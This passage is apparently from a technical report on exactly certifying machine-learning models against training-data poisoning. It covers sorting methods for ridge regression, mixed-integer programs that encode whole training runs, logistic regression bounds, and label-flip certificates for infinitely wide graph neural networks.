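Meyer and colleagues applied their method to data on US mortgage application decisions, data for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, and the ones and sevens from MNIST. The table shows the percentage of test predictions that no permitted set of label changes could reverse.

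| Share of labels that may be wrong | Mortgages | Income | Ones and sevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 88.1 | 81.4 | 96.3 |
| 1% | 61.3 | 50.7 | 84.4 |
| 2% | 33.7 | 23.3 | 60.8 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.7 | 13.1 |

Because the method is exact, the other 49.3% of income predictions can be reversed by changing 1% of the training labels. For each one, the method identifies a set of label changes that would reverse it. The income data covers one US state, Wisconsin, with about 26,000 training examples, so 1% is about 260 labels. The number of ways to choose 260 labels has more than 600 digits, but the method sorts the weights instead of trying every choice.

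The percentages measure stability, not accuracy, because a wrong prediction that cannot change also counts as stable. On clean data, the best mortgage model was right only 61.9% of the time. The percentages also treat each prediction separately. Finding the single attack that reverses the most predictions takes more than sorting one list.

### How much a box around the coefficients loses

Meyer and colleagues also tried a method that requires less computation. It finds the exact lowest and highest value of each coefficient, then checks predictions over the whole box formed by these ranges. The box can contain combinations of coefficients that no training set produces, as in the earlier two-parameter example. With 2% of labels uncertain, about 80% of the income and digit predictions were stable, but the box method certified none of them. At 1%, it certified 90% of the digit predictions and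 over 60% of the income predictions. These models used a stronger penalty than those in the table, which slightly reduced their accuracy.

The box saves time when there are many predictions to check, because the developer computes it only once. Checking 10,000 income predictions took 30.7 seconds with the box and 383.5 seconds with the exact method. Six minutes is a short wait for exact answers, so the box is worth using only when a system needs results very quickly or has far more predictions to check.

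A general solver would be a poor choice here. Meyer and colleagues also wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, and the solver took 498.8 seconds for 100 income predictions, while the sorting method took 2.5 seconds. The tasks differed slightly, because the solver had a fixed budget of 10% of the labels, while the sorting method kept flipping labels until each prediction changed. Even so, the roughly 200-fold difference shows how much slower a solver can be when it does not use a problem's simple structure.

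The same calculation works for gradient descent that stops early, provided the model is linear, the loss is squared error and only labels change. In the earlier example with three identical training points, three steps of training give a prediction of 7/24 times the sum of the labels. Changing one label from 1 to −1 lowers the prediction by 2 × 7/24, from 0.875 to 0.292, the exact minimum found before.

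Meyer and colleagues suggest extending the guarantee to neural networks by training only a linear last layer and keeping the earlier layers as a fixed feature extractor. The guarantee then depends on the earlier layers having been trained on data the attacker could not tamper with.

### Linear regression with removed examples

Changing features or removing examples alters XᵀX, so the weights z are no longer fixed. For removal, the difficulty of computing the exact maximum depends on the number of coefficients.

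With one coefficient and no constant term, least squares gives θ = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². After the attacker removes some examples, θ is below a value t exactly when the sum of xᵢyᵢ − t·xᵢ² over the remaining examples is negative. For a given t, each example contributes a separate term, so the attacker minimizes the sum by removing the examples with the n largest positive terms. The developer can find the smallest possible θ to any desired precision by repeating this test with different values of t.

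Adding a constant term breaks this separation. If m examples remain, the slope of the fitted line is

slope = (m Σxᵢyᵢ − Σxᵢ Σyᵢ) / (m Σxᵢ² − (Σxᵢ)²)

The slope formula multiplies sums together, so the effect of removing one example depends on which others have been removed. Consider five points: (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, −1) and two copies of (10, 10). The attacker wants to remove two points to make the slope as low as possible.

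| Removed points | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | 0.967 |
| (1, −1) | 0.896 |
| One copy of (10, 10) | 0.948 |
| (0, 0) | 0.961 |
| (−1, 1) | 1.094 |
| (1, −1) and (0, 0) | 0.818 |
| Both copies of (10, 10) | −1.000 |

A greedy attacker first removes (1, −1), which lowers the slope most, and then (0, 0), the best second choice, leaving a slope of 0.818. Removing both copies of (10, 10) instead gives a slope of −1. Removing just one copy changes the slope little while the other remains, so a test that ranks examples by their individual influence misses the worst attack. Trying all ten pairs finds it, but for 100 points and a budget of 5 the developer would again have to check 79 million sets.

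One way to get a bound is to let the attacker remove fractions of examples. Each example then has a weight between 0 and 1, and the total weight removed can be at most n. This is a relaxation because it still allows every removal of whole examples. The slope changes continuously as the weights move from the full dataset to any such removal, provided the remaining points never all have the same x. So if the slope starts positive and no permitted weights make it zero, no removal of whole examples can make it negative.

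For a slope of zero and a fixed constant term b, the conditions for a least-squares fit are

Σwᵢ(yᵢ − b) = 0 and Σwᵢxᵢ(yᵢ − b) = 0

Both are linear in the weights wᵢ, so standard linear programming can quickly determine whether suitable weights exist. The developer still has to rule out every possible b, including values between those on a grid. Fixing the coefficient of interest leaves d − 1 of the d coefficients unknown. If each needs 100 small intervals, a model with three coefficients requires 10,000 checks and one with ten requires 10¹⁸. This approach can certify regressions with very few coefficients, but it soon requires too much computation as the number grows.

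### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of simple tests, such as whether income exceeds a threshold. The learner builds the tree from the top by choosing the test that best separates the labels, splitting the training data by the result, and repeating this on each part. Removing one example can change the first test, which changes the data that reaches every later test, so a small change in the data can produce an entirely different tree. No formula like the weighted sum for ridge regression describes all the outcomes. Meyer and colleagues consider an exact analysis currently impractical for decision trees.

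*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) bounds the effect of poisoning by abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a summary of many possible inputs at once. Here the summary represents every training set that can be made by removing up to n examples from the original, and the analysis follows every choice the tree learner could make on any of these sets.

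As a simplified example, suppose a learner chooses the test with the fewest training errors, and the attacker may remove two examples. On the full data, test P makes one error, test Q makes two and test R makes five. Assume each side of every test has a majority large enough that two removals cannot change its label. After the removals, P makes 0 or 1 errors, Q makes 0 to 2, and R makes 3 to 5. The learner can never choose R, because R makes at least 3 errors and P makes at most 1. The analysis cannot rule out P or Q, so it follows the test input through both.

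Suppose test P puts the input in a group of 12 examples, 10 of them labeled A, and test Q puts it in a group of 9, 7 of them labeled A. Even if the attacker removes two A examples from either group, A still wins, by 8 to 2 or 5 to 2. The method therefore certifies the prediction without building a separate tree for every possible removal. If B could win in the group after Q, the method would return no certificate.

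That failure would not prove that an attack exists. Suppose the one example that P gets wrong is also one of the two that Q gets wrong. Removing it reduces both tests' errors by one, and removing the other example that Q gets wrong can at most bring Q level with P. If the learner breaks ties in favour of P, it will never choose Q. The separate ranges still allow P to make 1 error while Q makes 0, because they don't account for both tests using the same remaining examples. The analysis may also overcount the budget by assuming that the attacker can use both removals to change the first test and then two more to change the final vote.

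## Exact analysis of a whole training run by mixed-integer programming

Sorting works for ridge regression and counting votes works for nearest neighbours because those learners have a simple structure. Gradient descent on a classifier usually offers no such shortcut, since every step depends on the earlier steps. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published a method that instead writes the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as a single mixed-integer program, and passes it to a general-purpose solver. If the solver finishes, it returns J* and a training set that causes that much damage.

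A mixed-integer program consists of variables, constraints on them, and an objective to maximise or minimise. Some variables must be whole numbers, and in this program those are all binary (0 or 1). The solver may pick any values that satisfy the constraints, so for any given choice by the attacker, the constraints must force every other variable to take the value it would have in the real training run.

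### The attacker's choices as variables

Each training example i has a binary variable sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 otherwise. The budget is then one constraint:

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N ≤ n

For bounded changes, the altered features x′ᵢ must satisfy

xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ

When sᵢ = 0, both limits equal xᵢ, so the features cannot change. When sᵢ = 1, each feature may move by up to ε. Similar constraints allow a label to change only when sᵢ = 1. For substitution, the limits for an altered example are the ends of the permitted range instead of xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε.

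The program uses the same sᵢ and x′ᵢ at every step in which example i appears, so an attacker cannot poison one set of examples in the first pass over the data and a different set in the second.

### Training as constraints

The program contains a separate copy of the model's parameters for each training step. A layer with weights W and constants b turns its inputs z into

u = Wz + b

Under poisoning, both W and z are unknown, so each term of Wz is a product of two variables and the program becomes quadratic. Such products are difficult for a solver because a solution that is better than all nearby ones may still be far from the best overall.

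After this multiplication, a ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose interval bound propagation shows that u must lie between −3 and 5. A binary variable a and the following constraints then give the ReLU's output z:

u ≤ z ≤ u + 3(1 − a)

0 ≤ z ≤ 5a

If a = 1, the first line forces z to equal u, and the second requires z to be at least 0. If a = 0, the second line forces z to be 0, and the first then requires u to be 0 or less. The numbers 3 and 5 are called big-M constants because textbooks write M for a number large enough never to exclude a legitimate value.

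Larger constants would also be correct, but they make the problem harder to solve. A solver begins by letting binary variables take fractional values. At u = 0, the output z should be 0, but with a = 0.375 the constraints allow any z up to 1.875. If the known limits on u were −30 and 50, the same a would allow z up to 18.75.

For an example with label y′ (0 or 1) and output ŷ, the hinge loss is max(0, r), where r = 1 − (2y′ − 1)ŷ. This is a ReLU applied to r, so the same kind of constraints encode it, with a binary variable h that is 1 when the example contributes to the gradient. The slope of the loss with respect to ŷ is −(2y′ − 1)h. With squared error, the slope is 2(ŷ − y′), which needs no binary variable.

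The backward pass computes how each weight affects the loss. It multiplies the slopes from the layer above by that layer's weights, and then by a, since an inactive ReLU has no effect on the loss. Multiplying the result by a weight's input gives that weight's gradient. Almost all of these operations are again products of unknowns. The update is the usual gradient descent step, which is linear in the gradients. If the attacker may delete examples, the batch size is also unknown, which adds another product.

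The constraints describe the training run exactly, except when u or r is zero. In that case they allow both values of the binary variable, whereas training code always uses the same slope at zero. The program can therefore include a run that the code would never produce.

### Test errors as the objective

The last part of the program applies the final parameters to the test set. A binary variable pⱼ is 1 if the model assigns test example j to class 1, and big-M constraints tie pⱼ to the sign of the model's output. The solver then maximises

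J = (sum of 1 − pⱼ over test examples in class 1) + (sum of pⱼ over test examples in class 0)

This counts the errors that a single attack causes across the whole test set, which avoids the looseness of certifying each test example separately.

Anyone who codes the method from the paper should correct two formulas. Sosnin and colleagues give the slope of the hinge loss as −2y′h, which would give examples labelled 0 a gradient of zero. Their formula for the test error counts correct predictions instead of wrong ones. These look like slips in the text and don't affect the idea behind the method.

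The group's earlier paper, *Abstract Gradient Training*, had already put a whole training run into one program, but it minimized or maximized a single parameter at a time, so it gave only a box around the parameters, with a separate range for each. With test errors as the objective, the solver considers only combinations of parameter values that training can reach. MIBP-Cert, by Lorenz and colleagues, also uses mixed-integer programs but solves them one training step at a time.

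Mixed-integer programs of this type cannot exactly represent cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, as Sosnin and colleagues note in *Abstract Gradient Training*. A developer would have to train with the hinge loss or squared error instead, or accept an approximation that gives an upper bound rather than the exact worst case. Momentum and Adam, two common refinements of gradient descent, fit the framework but require extra variables at each step.

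### How branch and bound finds the worst case

The four-point classifier from the start of the report, with training points at −2, −1, 1 and 2, is small enough to solve by hand. Flipping an outer label lowers θ by 0.8 from its clean value of 1.2, and flipping an inner one lowers it by 0.4, so training reduces to a single constraint:

θ = 1.2 − 0.8s₁ − 0.4s₂ − 0.4s₃ − 0.8s₄

The sign of θ decides all four test predictions, so one binary variable e is enough to record whether they are wrong, and J = 4e. The constraint that links e to θ is

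θ ≤ M(1 − e) − δe

where M is a number that θ cannot exceed and δ is a tiny positive number that settles ties. If e = 1, θ must be negative. If e = 0, the constraint only repeats that θ is at most M.

Suppose the attacker may flip one label and M is 1.2. The solver first drops the requirement that variables be whole numbers, which makes the program easier to solve. The lowest possible θ is 0.4, so e can be at most about 0.67 and J at most 2.67, which is the first dual bound. The clean training set is also permitted and causes 0 errors, so at this stage J* lies between 0 and 2.67.

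The solver now splits the problem into two cases. If e = 0, J is 0. If e = 1, θ would have to be negative, but θ is at least 0.4, so the solver discards that case. J* is therefore 0. With two flips, setting s₁ and s₄ to 1 gives the 4 errors found earlier. This is the maximum for four test points, so the solver can stop at once.

A larger program needs many more splits, but the procedure is the same. The solver can discard any case whose bound is no higher than the damage from the best attack found so far. The highest bound among the remaining cases is the dual bound for the whole problem. This bound falls as the solver splits cases, the damage from the best attack rises as the solver finds better ones, and the two meet at J*.

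If the solver runs out of time, the best solution it has found is still a real attack, and the dual bound is still a valid certificate. The solver can also start from any published attack, which can help it discard weak cases sooner.

Products of two continuous variables require a different kind of split. Suppose θ and x each lie between −1 and 1, and the program contains w = θx. Solvers replace this equation with four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope, which allow every correct value of w and some wrong ones. At θ = 0 and x = 0, they allow w to be anything from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of θ at 0 halves the largest possible error, from 1 to 0.5. The solver keeps splitting until the remaining errors are within its tolerance, and a network with thousands of such products can require an enormous number of splits.

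### Three ways to help the solver

General-purpose solvers treat the model's parameters as free variables, although the training data determines all of them. Sosnin and colleagues use this fact in a **local search** for better attacks. It starts from the solver's best attack so far and swaps a few of the altered examples for clean ones, keeping the total within the budget. A GPU retrains the model on many candidate sets in parallel. If one does more damage, it becomes the solver's new best attack. If none does, the search tries larger swaps. A better attack raises the lower bound on the worst-case damage, but the search usually leaves the dual bound unchanged. For label flips, the search can eventually try every permitted set, which proves the answer without branch and bound, but Sosnin and colleagues say this happens only for very small budgets, such as four flips or fewer.

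**Tighter limits on the test outputs** lower the dual bound. The big-M constants for the test predictions matter most, because they accumulate looseness from every earlier step. In the four-point example with one flip, replacing M = 1.2 with M = 10 raises the first dual bound from 2.67 to 3.84. A developer who instead starts by solving for the lowest and highest θ learns that θ lies between 0.4 and 1.2. No test prediction can be wrong in that range, so the main program is already solved.

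Finding exact limits on the model's output for every test example would take two extra programs per example, each about as hard as the original. Sosnin and colleagues instead introduce one stand-in input that can equal any of the test points, and solve for the model's lowest and highest output on it. For 40 test examples, this takes 2 extra programs instead of 80. The resulting limits are looser than individual ones, but the solver can spend more time on each program. The solver also doesn't have to finish the extra programs, because a dual bound is still a valid limit.

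**Separate variables for substituted points** also lower the dual bound. In the simpler formulation of a substitution attack, any training example might be the altered one, so every example needs constants wide enough for any permitted point. Suppose the attacker on the four-point classifier may replace one point with any point between −10 and 10. After the first step, θ lies between −1.2 and 3. The output for the example at 1 lies in that same range, but if the example might have been moved to any permitted point, the limits on its output widen to −30 and 30.

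In the improved formulation, the original examples keep their known features, and the program adds n new points that may lie anywhere in the permitted range. Binary variables encode which original gradients are dropped and which new ones replace them. Only the new points need the wide limits. The program has more variables, but the solver's first bound is much closer to the true optimum.

### Results on three small datasets

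Sosnin and colleagues tested the method with Gurobi 13.0, a commercial solver, and allowed one hour and 8 processor threads per problem. Every model had a single linear layer. Iris contains flower measurements, Diabetes contains patient measurements and a disease progression score, and Halfmoons contains artificial points in two interlocking half circles. For Halfmoons, they expanded the two coordinates into nine polynomial features before training, which lets a linear model produce a curved boundary.

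| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | Substitute up to 8 examples | Worst case proved |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | Shift up to 50 labels by up to 0.5 | Worst case proved |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 9 | Flip labels | Worst case proved for up to 5 flips, upper bound beyond that |

The Iris experiments mainly tested the three improvements. The model trained for four passes over the data in batches of 20, for a total of 16 updates. Tightening the limits on the test outputs reduced the big-M constants considerably, and adding separate variables for substituted points reduced them further. Both changes made the dual bound fall faster but did little to help the solver find attacks. Adding the local search produced strong attacks quickly and substantially shortened the time to a proof. The published plot of these runs covers only about 150 seconds.

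On the Diabetes dataset, the attacker tried to keep the model from converging by maximising the training loss averaged over the whole run. The attacker could alter almost a sixth of the labels, which were on a scale from 0 to 1, so a shift of 0.5 is half the scale. Under the optimal attack, the training loss oscillated over about 30 steps instead of settling.

That result is weaker than it may appear, for two reasons. First, the program measures the loss against the altered labels. If the attacker moves 50 of 320 labels by 0.5, each away from the model's prediction, the mean squared error rises by at least 0.039 even if the model does not change. Second, label changes cannot make a stable run of this kind diverge. In a linear model with squared error, the features and the learning rate determine how strongly one step's parameters affect the next, and the attacker controls neither. The altered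 labels can only shift the parameters by limited amounts, perhaps in different directions from batch to batch. The attack is still the worst one for the stated objective, but that objective is a poor measure of the final model's error on new patients.

On Halfmoons, the solver proved the worst case for budgets of up to five flips. Relatively few flips shifted the decision boundary enough to cause many errors. For budgets of six or more, the solver ran out of time with a gap remaining between the best attack it had found and the dual bound. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to weaker relaxations at larger budgets. The relaxed problem allows fractional marker variables, so the budget can be spread over many partly altered examples, which a real attacker cannot do. A larger budget allows more of these partial alterations.

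### Why 50 labels were easier than 6

The budget alone is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is. The solver could handle 50 altered labels among 320 examples on Diabetes but not 6 among 100 on Halfmoons, mostly because the models differ. Diabetes uses fixed features, a linear model and squared error, so every training step is linear in the unknowns. The only binary variables needed are the 320 that mark altered examples, and the only products are the squares in the objective. On Halfmoons, the hinge loss adds a binary variable each time training uses an example.

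The same comparison shows that the experiments tested little of the full formulation. Because the Halfmoons attacker cannot change features, every product of unknowns in that program includes a binary variable, and a solver can rewrite such products exactly as linear constraints. Only the Iris attack, in which features and weights are both unknown, required multiplying two continuous unknowns during training.

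The formulation covers ReLU networks with any number of layers, but none of the experiments included a hidden layer, which would make the program much larger. In the standard formulation, the Iris run evaluates 80 examples in each of four passes, so it uses 320 binary variables for the hinge loss, 80 to mark altered examples, 80 for the labels and 20 for the test predictions. One hidden layer of ten ReLUs would add 3,200 binary variables for training and 200 for the test. It would also add products of unknown weights and activations at every evaluation.

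*Abstract Gradient Training* also estimates that, in general, the number of binary variables grows in proportion to the product of the network's width, its depth, the batch size and the number of steps. The number of quadratic constraints also includes a term that grows with the square of the width. Sosnin and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept and claim exact certification only for small, linear models. The results don't show that a solver could finish the program for even a very small network with a hidden layer.

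### Comparison with brute-force retraining

For up to five flips on Halfmoons, a developer could also find the worst case by retraining on each of the 79 million permitted training sets counted earlier. To finish within the solver's hour, a computer would need to train about 22,000 models per second. One pass over 100 examples with nine features takes about 3,600 arithmetic operations. If each model took 50 passes to train, the computer would need to perform about 4 billion operations per second, which an ordinary laptop can do.

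With six flips, the count rises to 1.27 billion training sets, and the required speed to about 350,000 models per second, or 64 billion operations per second. A graphics processor's theoretical speed is far higher, although real programs reach only part of it. On this estimate, a well-written brute-force search would handle at least as many flips as the solver on Halfmoons, and possibly more. The paper's own exhaustive version of the local search stopped at around four flips, so branch and bound gained about one flip over it. The Halfmoons result is better evidence that the formulation works than that it is the best tool for this problem.

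Brute force is impractical on Diabetes. The training loss there is a convex function of the labels, so it reaches its maximum when every altered label moves by the full 0.5 in one direction or the other. This leaves finitely many candidates, but there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 50 of the 320 labels, and 2⁵⁰ combinations of directions for each choice. The solver ruled all of them out within an hour.

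Iris is the clearest case for the method. The attacker can place up to eight new points anywhere in a continuous range, so there are infinitely many possible training sets, and no sorting rule is known for a classifier trained with several steps of hinge loss. Retraining, however fast, could not have produced the proof that the solver provided.

### Exact bounds for logistic regression

Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, uses the cross-entropy loss, which the program above cannot represent exactly. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, handle this loss by leaving out the training steps. Their model minimises the loss plus a penalty on large coefficients. This minimum is unique, so the program needs only the condition that the gradient is zero, and the answer does not depend on a random seed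 or the order of the data.

The attacker in their study adds points with prescribed labels and chooses the features, each between 0 and 1, to maximise the model's loss on the clean training data. The gradient contains the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the model's output for an example, with its sign reversed if the label is 1. To avoid writing the sigmoid as a constraint, Costa and colleagues give each example a variable α between 0 and 1 and use the inequality

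log(1 + e^v) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αv ≥ 0

The left side is never negative, and it is zero only when α equals the sigmoid of v. A single constraint that the left sides sum to at most zero therefore makes each of them zero, so every α has the correct value. The zero-gradient condition also lets Costa and colleagues replace the products αv in that sum with the penalty on the coefficients, which makes the constraint convex and so much easier for a solver to handle.

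The only difficult products left involve the attacker's points, so their number depends on how many points the attacker adds and how many features each has, not on the amount of clean data. In the program for a full training run, by contrast, every clean example adds variables at each step that uses it.

Costa and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with budgets between 5% and 20% of the training set. Adding 5% to the training data, using attacks found by a local solver, lowered a spam filter's average test accuracy by 26 percentage points but a breast cancer classifier's by only 1.4. The local solver does not prove that its attacks are optimal. With a one-hour limit, the new formulation gave substantially lower upper bounds on the worst case than a direct encoding of the sigmoid, but it remained difficult to prove that an attack was the worst possible.

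In preliminary tests on logistic regression, Gurobi 13.0 produced much weaker dual bounds than SCIP, an open-source solver, for both formulations. Sosnin and colleagues used Gurobi for all their experiments, so another solver might produce tighter bounds on their program, although it is a different problem and the logistic regression results may not be a good guide.

Even simpler models have been hard to analyze exactly when the attacker can choose features. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala et al., 2025) formulates the attack on ridge regression as a mixed-integer program with some categorical features. According to Costa and colleagues, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues could solve only toy examples to a proven optimum, and turned to a faster method that finds good attacks without proving that they are the worst. The sorting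 method for ridge regression does not help here because it requires fixed features.

None of these results covers a network with a hidden layer. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues had already computed exact certificates against label flips for such networks in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). They treated the networks as infinitely wide, which removes the unknown hidden weights from the problem.

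## Exact analysis of very wide networks

Unknown hidden weights make a training run hard to encode, but the analysis can avoid them when the network is very wide. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose training is a convex problem. A solver can find the worst case for the support vector machine without representing any hidden weights, and the answer also holds for the infinitely wide network.

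### Why width simplifies training

The connection runs through the neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. This one compares the gradients of the network's output, each of which lists how much the output changes when each parameter changes:

Q(x, x′) = (gradient of f at x) · (gradient of f at x′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Q(x, x′) determines how far a training step on x′ moves the prediction at x. If Q stayed the same throughout training, the labels and the values of Q for all pairs of inputs would be enough to calculate the final predictions.

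In a narrow network Q changes, because the gradients depend on the parameters. A toy network with w hidden units shows how this effect fades:

f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_w v_w) x / √w

Suppose every u starts at 1, and half of the v's start at 1 and the other half at −1. The output is then 0 for every x, and Q(1, 1) is 2. One training step with the hinge loss and a learning rate of 0.5, on a single example at x = 1 with the label +1, moves every parameter by 0.5/√w. The output at x = 1 rises from 0 to 1, and Q(1, 1) rises from 2 to 2 + 0.5/w. The output rises by the same amount at any width, but Q(1, 1) rises by 0.25 with two hidden units and by only 0.0005 with a thousand. A wide network can therefore learn through tiny changes to many parameters while its gradients stay almost the same.

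In the infinite-width limit, Q keeps its initial value, which equals its average over random initialisations. It depends on the architecture and the features but not on the labels.

### Turning two levels into one

The attacker's problem has an outer level, where the attacker chooses the labels, and an inner level, where training minimises the loss on those labels. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, by Sabanayagam and colleagues, merges the two levels. It relies on a 2021 result by Chen and colleagues that an infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer matches a support vector machine with Q as its kernel.

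The support vector machine predicts the sign of

f(t) = β₁y₁Q(t, x₁) + β₂y₂Q(t, x₂) + … + β_m y_m Q(t, x_m)

for a test input t and m labelled examples. Training finds the weights β, each between 0 and a constant C that the developer sets. A smaller C means a stronger penalty. Because the training problem is convex, a set of weights is optimal exactly when each example satisfies a condition on its margin, yᵢf(xᵢ):

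- If the margin is above 1, βᵢ is 0.
- If the margin is below 1, βᵢ is C.
- If the margin is exactly 1, βᵢ may lie anywhere from 0 to C.

With these conditions as constraints, the solver chooses the labels and the weights together, and the inner problem disappears.

The four-point classifier from the start of the report becomes a support vector machine if we use the kernel xx′ and train it to the optimum instead of for one step. With C = 1, the clean labels give θ = 1. Flipping the label at 2 gives θ = 0.5. The point at −2 then has margin 1 and weight βᵢ = 0.25, while the other three points have margins below 1 and weights of 1. θ is the sum of the terms βᵢyᵢxᵢ, which here is 0.5 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.5. Flipping both outer labels gives θ = −0.5. So one flip causes no errors and two flips cause four, as before.

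Label flips allow an exact answer because every value of Q is a known constant. The only products of unknowns involve a label, which is −1 or +1, and linear constraints can express these exactly. Each labelled example needs three binary variables, one for its label and two for the conditions on its margin. The network's width, depth and number of training steps do not affect the size of the program. With 20 labelled examples, the program has 60 binary variables. The Iris program had 500, although its model had no hidden layer.

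### One prediction or the whole test set

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested the method on graph neural networks, which classify each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. The method suits these tasks because they usually have few labels. The experiments used two-class versions of the citation graphs Cora-ML (1,245 nodes and 2,500 links) and Citeseer (1,239 nodes and 1,849 links), as well as Polblogs, a graph of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. Each model had 20 labelled nodes, so a budget of 5% allows one label to be flipped.

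The simpler certificate covers one prediction at a time. With one flip on Cora-ML, 79.1% of test nodes were both correctly classified and certified for APPNP, which spreads predictions along the links in the manner of PageRank. The figure was 52.8% for GraphSAGE, which adds up the features of neighbouring nodes, and 22.7% for a plain network that ignores the links. With four flips, no model had any predictions that were both correct and certified.

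These figures are computed as if the attacker could choose new flips for each test node. A real attacker poisons the training set only once and may be unable to change all those predictions with the same flips. A **collective certificate** gives the largest number of predictions that a single set of flips can change. Its program adds one binary variable per test node and maximises the number of changed predictions.

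The table gives the percentage of predictions that survive the worst single attack on a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design that averages features over neighbours. Sabanayagam and colleagues computed it on random samples of 50 unlabelled nodes and averaged the results over five random choices of labelled nodes.

| Labels flipped, out of 20 | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
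| 1 | 86.4 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| 4 | 43.6 | 35.6 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| 6 | 41.6 | 21.6 | 42.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 4.4 |

With four flips on Cora-ML, the individual certificates cover no predictions and the collective certificate covers 43.6% of them. Both figures are exact, so every prediction can be changed by some set of four flips, but on average no single set changes more than 56.4% of them. A person who depends on one prediction needs the individual certificate, because the collective figure is only a total, and which predictions survive depends on the flips the attacker chooses.

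### How robustness changes with budget and architecture

On Cora-ML and Polblogs, the attacker gains almost nothing by going from three flips to six, but a great deal by going from six to ten. Sabanayagam and colleagues found such plateaus for most architectures and do not know what causes them. The graph cannot fully explain them, because the plain network also shows a nearly flat stretch on synthetic data.

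Perhaps a few flips are enough to make the model predict the same class for almost every input. Predictions that were already for this class would stay the same until the attacker made many more flips. With two classes of similar size, this would leave a little under half of the predictions unchanged, which fits the plateaus near 42%. The experiments do not test this explanation.

Using the links helped against small attacks. With one flip on Cora-ML, the worst attack left 66.0% of the plain network's predictions unchanged, about 20 percentage points fewer than for the GCN. With ten flips, the plain network did better, keeping 17.2% of its predictions compared with the GCN's 8.4%. Removing the ReLUs from a GCN improved its average rank on each dataset. The largest gain was on Polblogs, where two flips left 89.6% of the simplified model's predictions unchanged, compared with 42.4% of the GCN's.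 Adding layers to networks with skip connections, which pass earlier features directly to later layers, did not make them more robust and sometimes made them less so.

These differences cannot come from looseness in the method, as they can when a developer compares upper bounds, but they could still be due to chance. Each run's figure is exact for its labelled nodes and test sample, but the averages cover only five runs. With two flips on Cora-ML, the simplified model led the GCN by 7.6 points, while the GCN's own results had a standard deviation of 10.7. No architecture was best on every graph.

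### Running time, and whether the solver was needed

For the two-class citation graphs, certifying one prediction took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The collective program for Cora-ML took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases.

Sabanayagam and colleagues say that trying every set of label flips is infeasible beyond one or two flips. That seems wrong for 20 binary labels, because there are only 60,460 ways to flip up to six of them and 1,048,576 ways to flip any number. A support vector machine with 20 training examples is also very small. If fitting one takes a millisecond, a computer could try every set of up to six flips in a minute and every possible labelling in about 17 minutes. The same pass would give the individual and collective answers for all the test nodes.

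The solver becomes useful with more labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues repeated some experiments with 40 labelled nodes, where there are about 9 billion ways to flip up to 30% of the labels. Checking them all at a millisecond each would take more than three months.

More classes also make the problem harder. On the full Citeseer graph, with six classes and 120 labels, solving the exact program for one prediction took 1 to 30 minutes. One flip cut the GCN's certified accuracy from 66% to 10.7%, and two flips cut it to zero. On the full Cora-ML graph, with seven classes, the exact program was too slow. A looser version, which lets the attacker choose different flips for each class's classifier, took about 20 minutes per node. On Citeseer, the looser version's results were at most 0.6 points below the exact ones.

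### A strong penalty removes the search

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a case in which no solver is needed. For each training example, add up the absolute values of Q between it and every training example, itself included. If C times the largest of these sums is at most 1, no margin can exceed 1, and every weight β equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction is then the sign of

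y₁Q(t, x₁) + y₂Q(t, x₂) + … + y_m Q(t, x_m)

This is a vote weighted by similarity. The best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the winning side, so sorting labels by contribution finds it exactly, as it does for ridge regression. In the four-point example, the largest sum is 12, so C can be at most 1/12. The parameter θ is then 6C on clean data, 2C after flipping one outer label and −2C after flipping both. The values 6, 2 and −2 are the same sums of pulls that determined the one-step classifier.

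With several classes, sorting is no longer enough, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that an exact certificate for a single model can still be computed in polynomial time. On CIFAR-10, they certified some predictions against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. The earlier solver-based method could handle only a few hundred labelled examples.

Although the network is infinitely wide, the CIFAR-10 certificate in effect covers a linear classifier on fixed features. The network receives these features from a separate network that had already learned from unlabelled images, and its one hidden layer has no non-linear activation. Its kernel is therefore proportional to the inner product of its inputs, as in the toy network above, apart from a possible constant for bias terms. The strong penalty can also reduce accuracy on clean data, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that their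 models remained competitive.

Training with squared error avoids the need for such a small C. An infinitely wide network then matches kernel regression, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that do not depend on the labels. Computing these weights requires the kernel value for every pair of training examples, which is about 2.5 billion values for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a single model of this kind only on the ones and sevens from MNIST.

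### Altered features and backdoors

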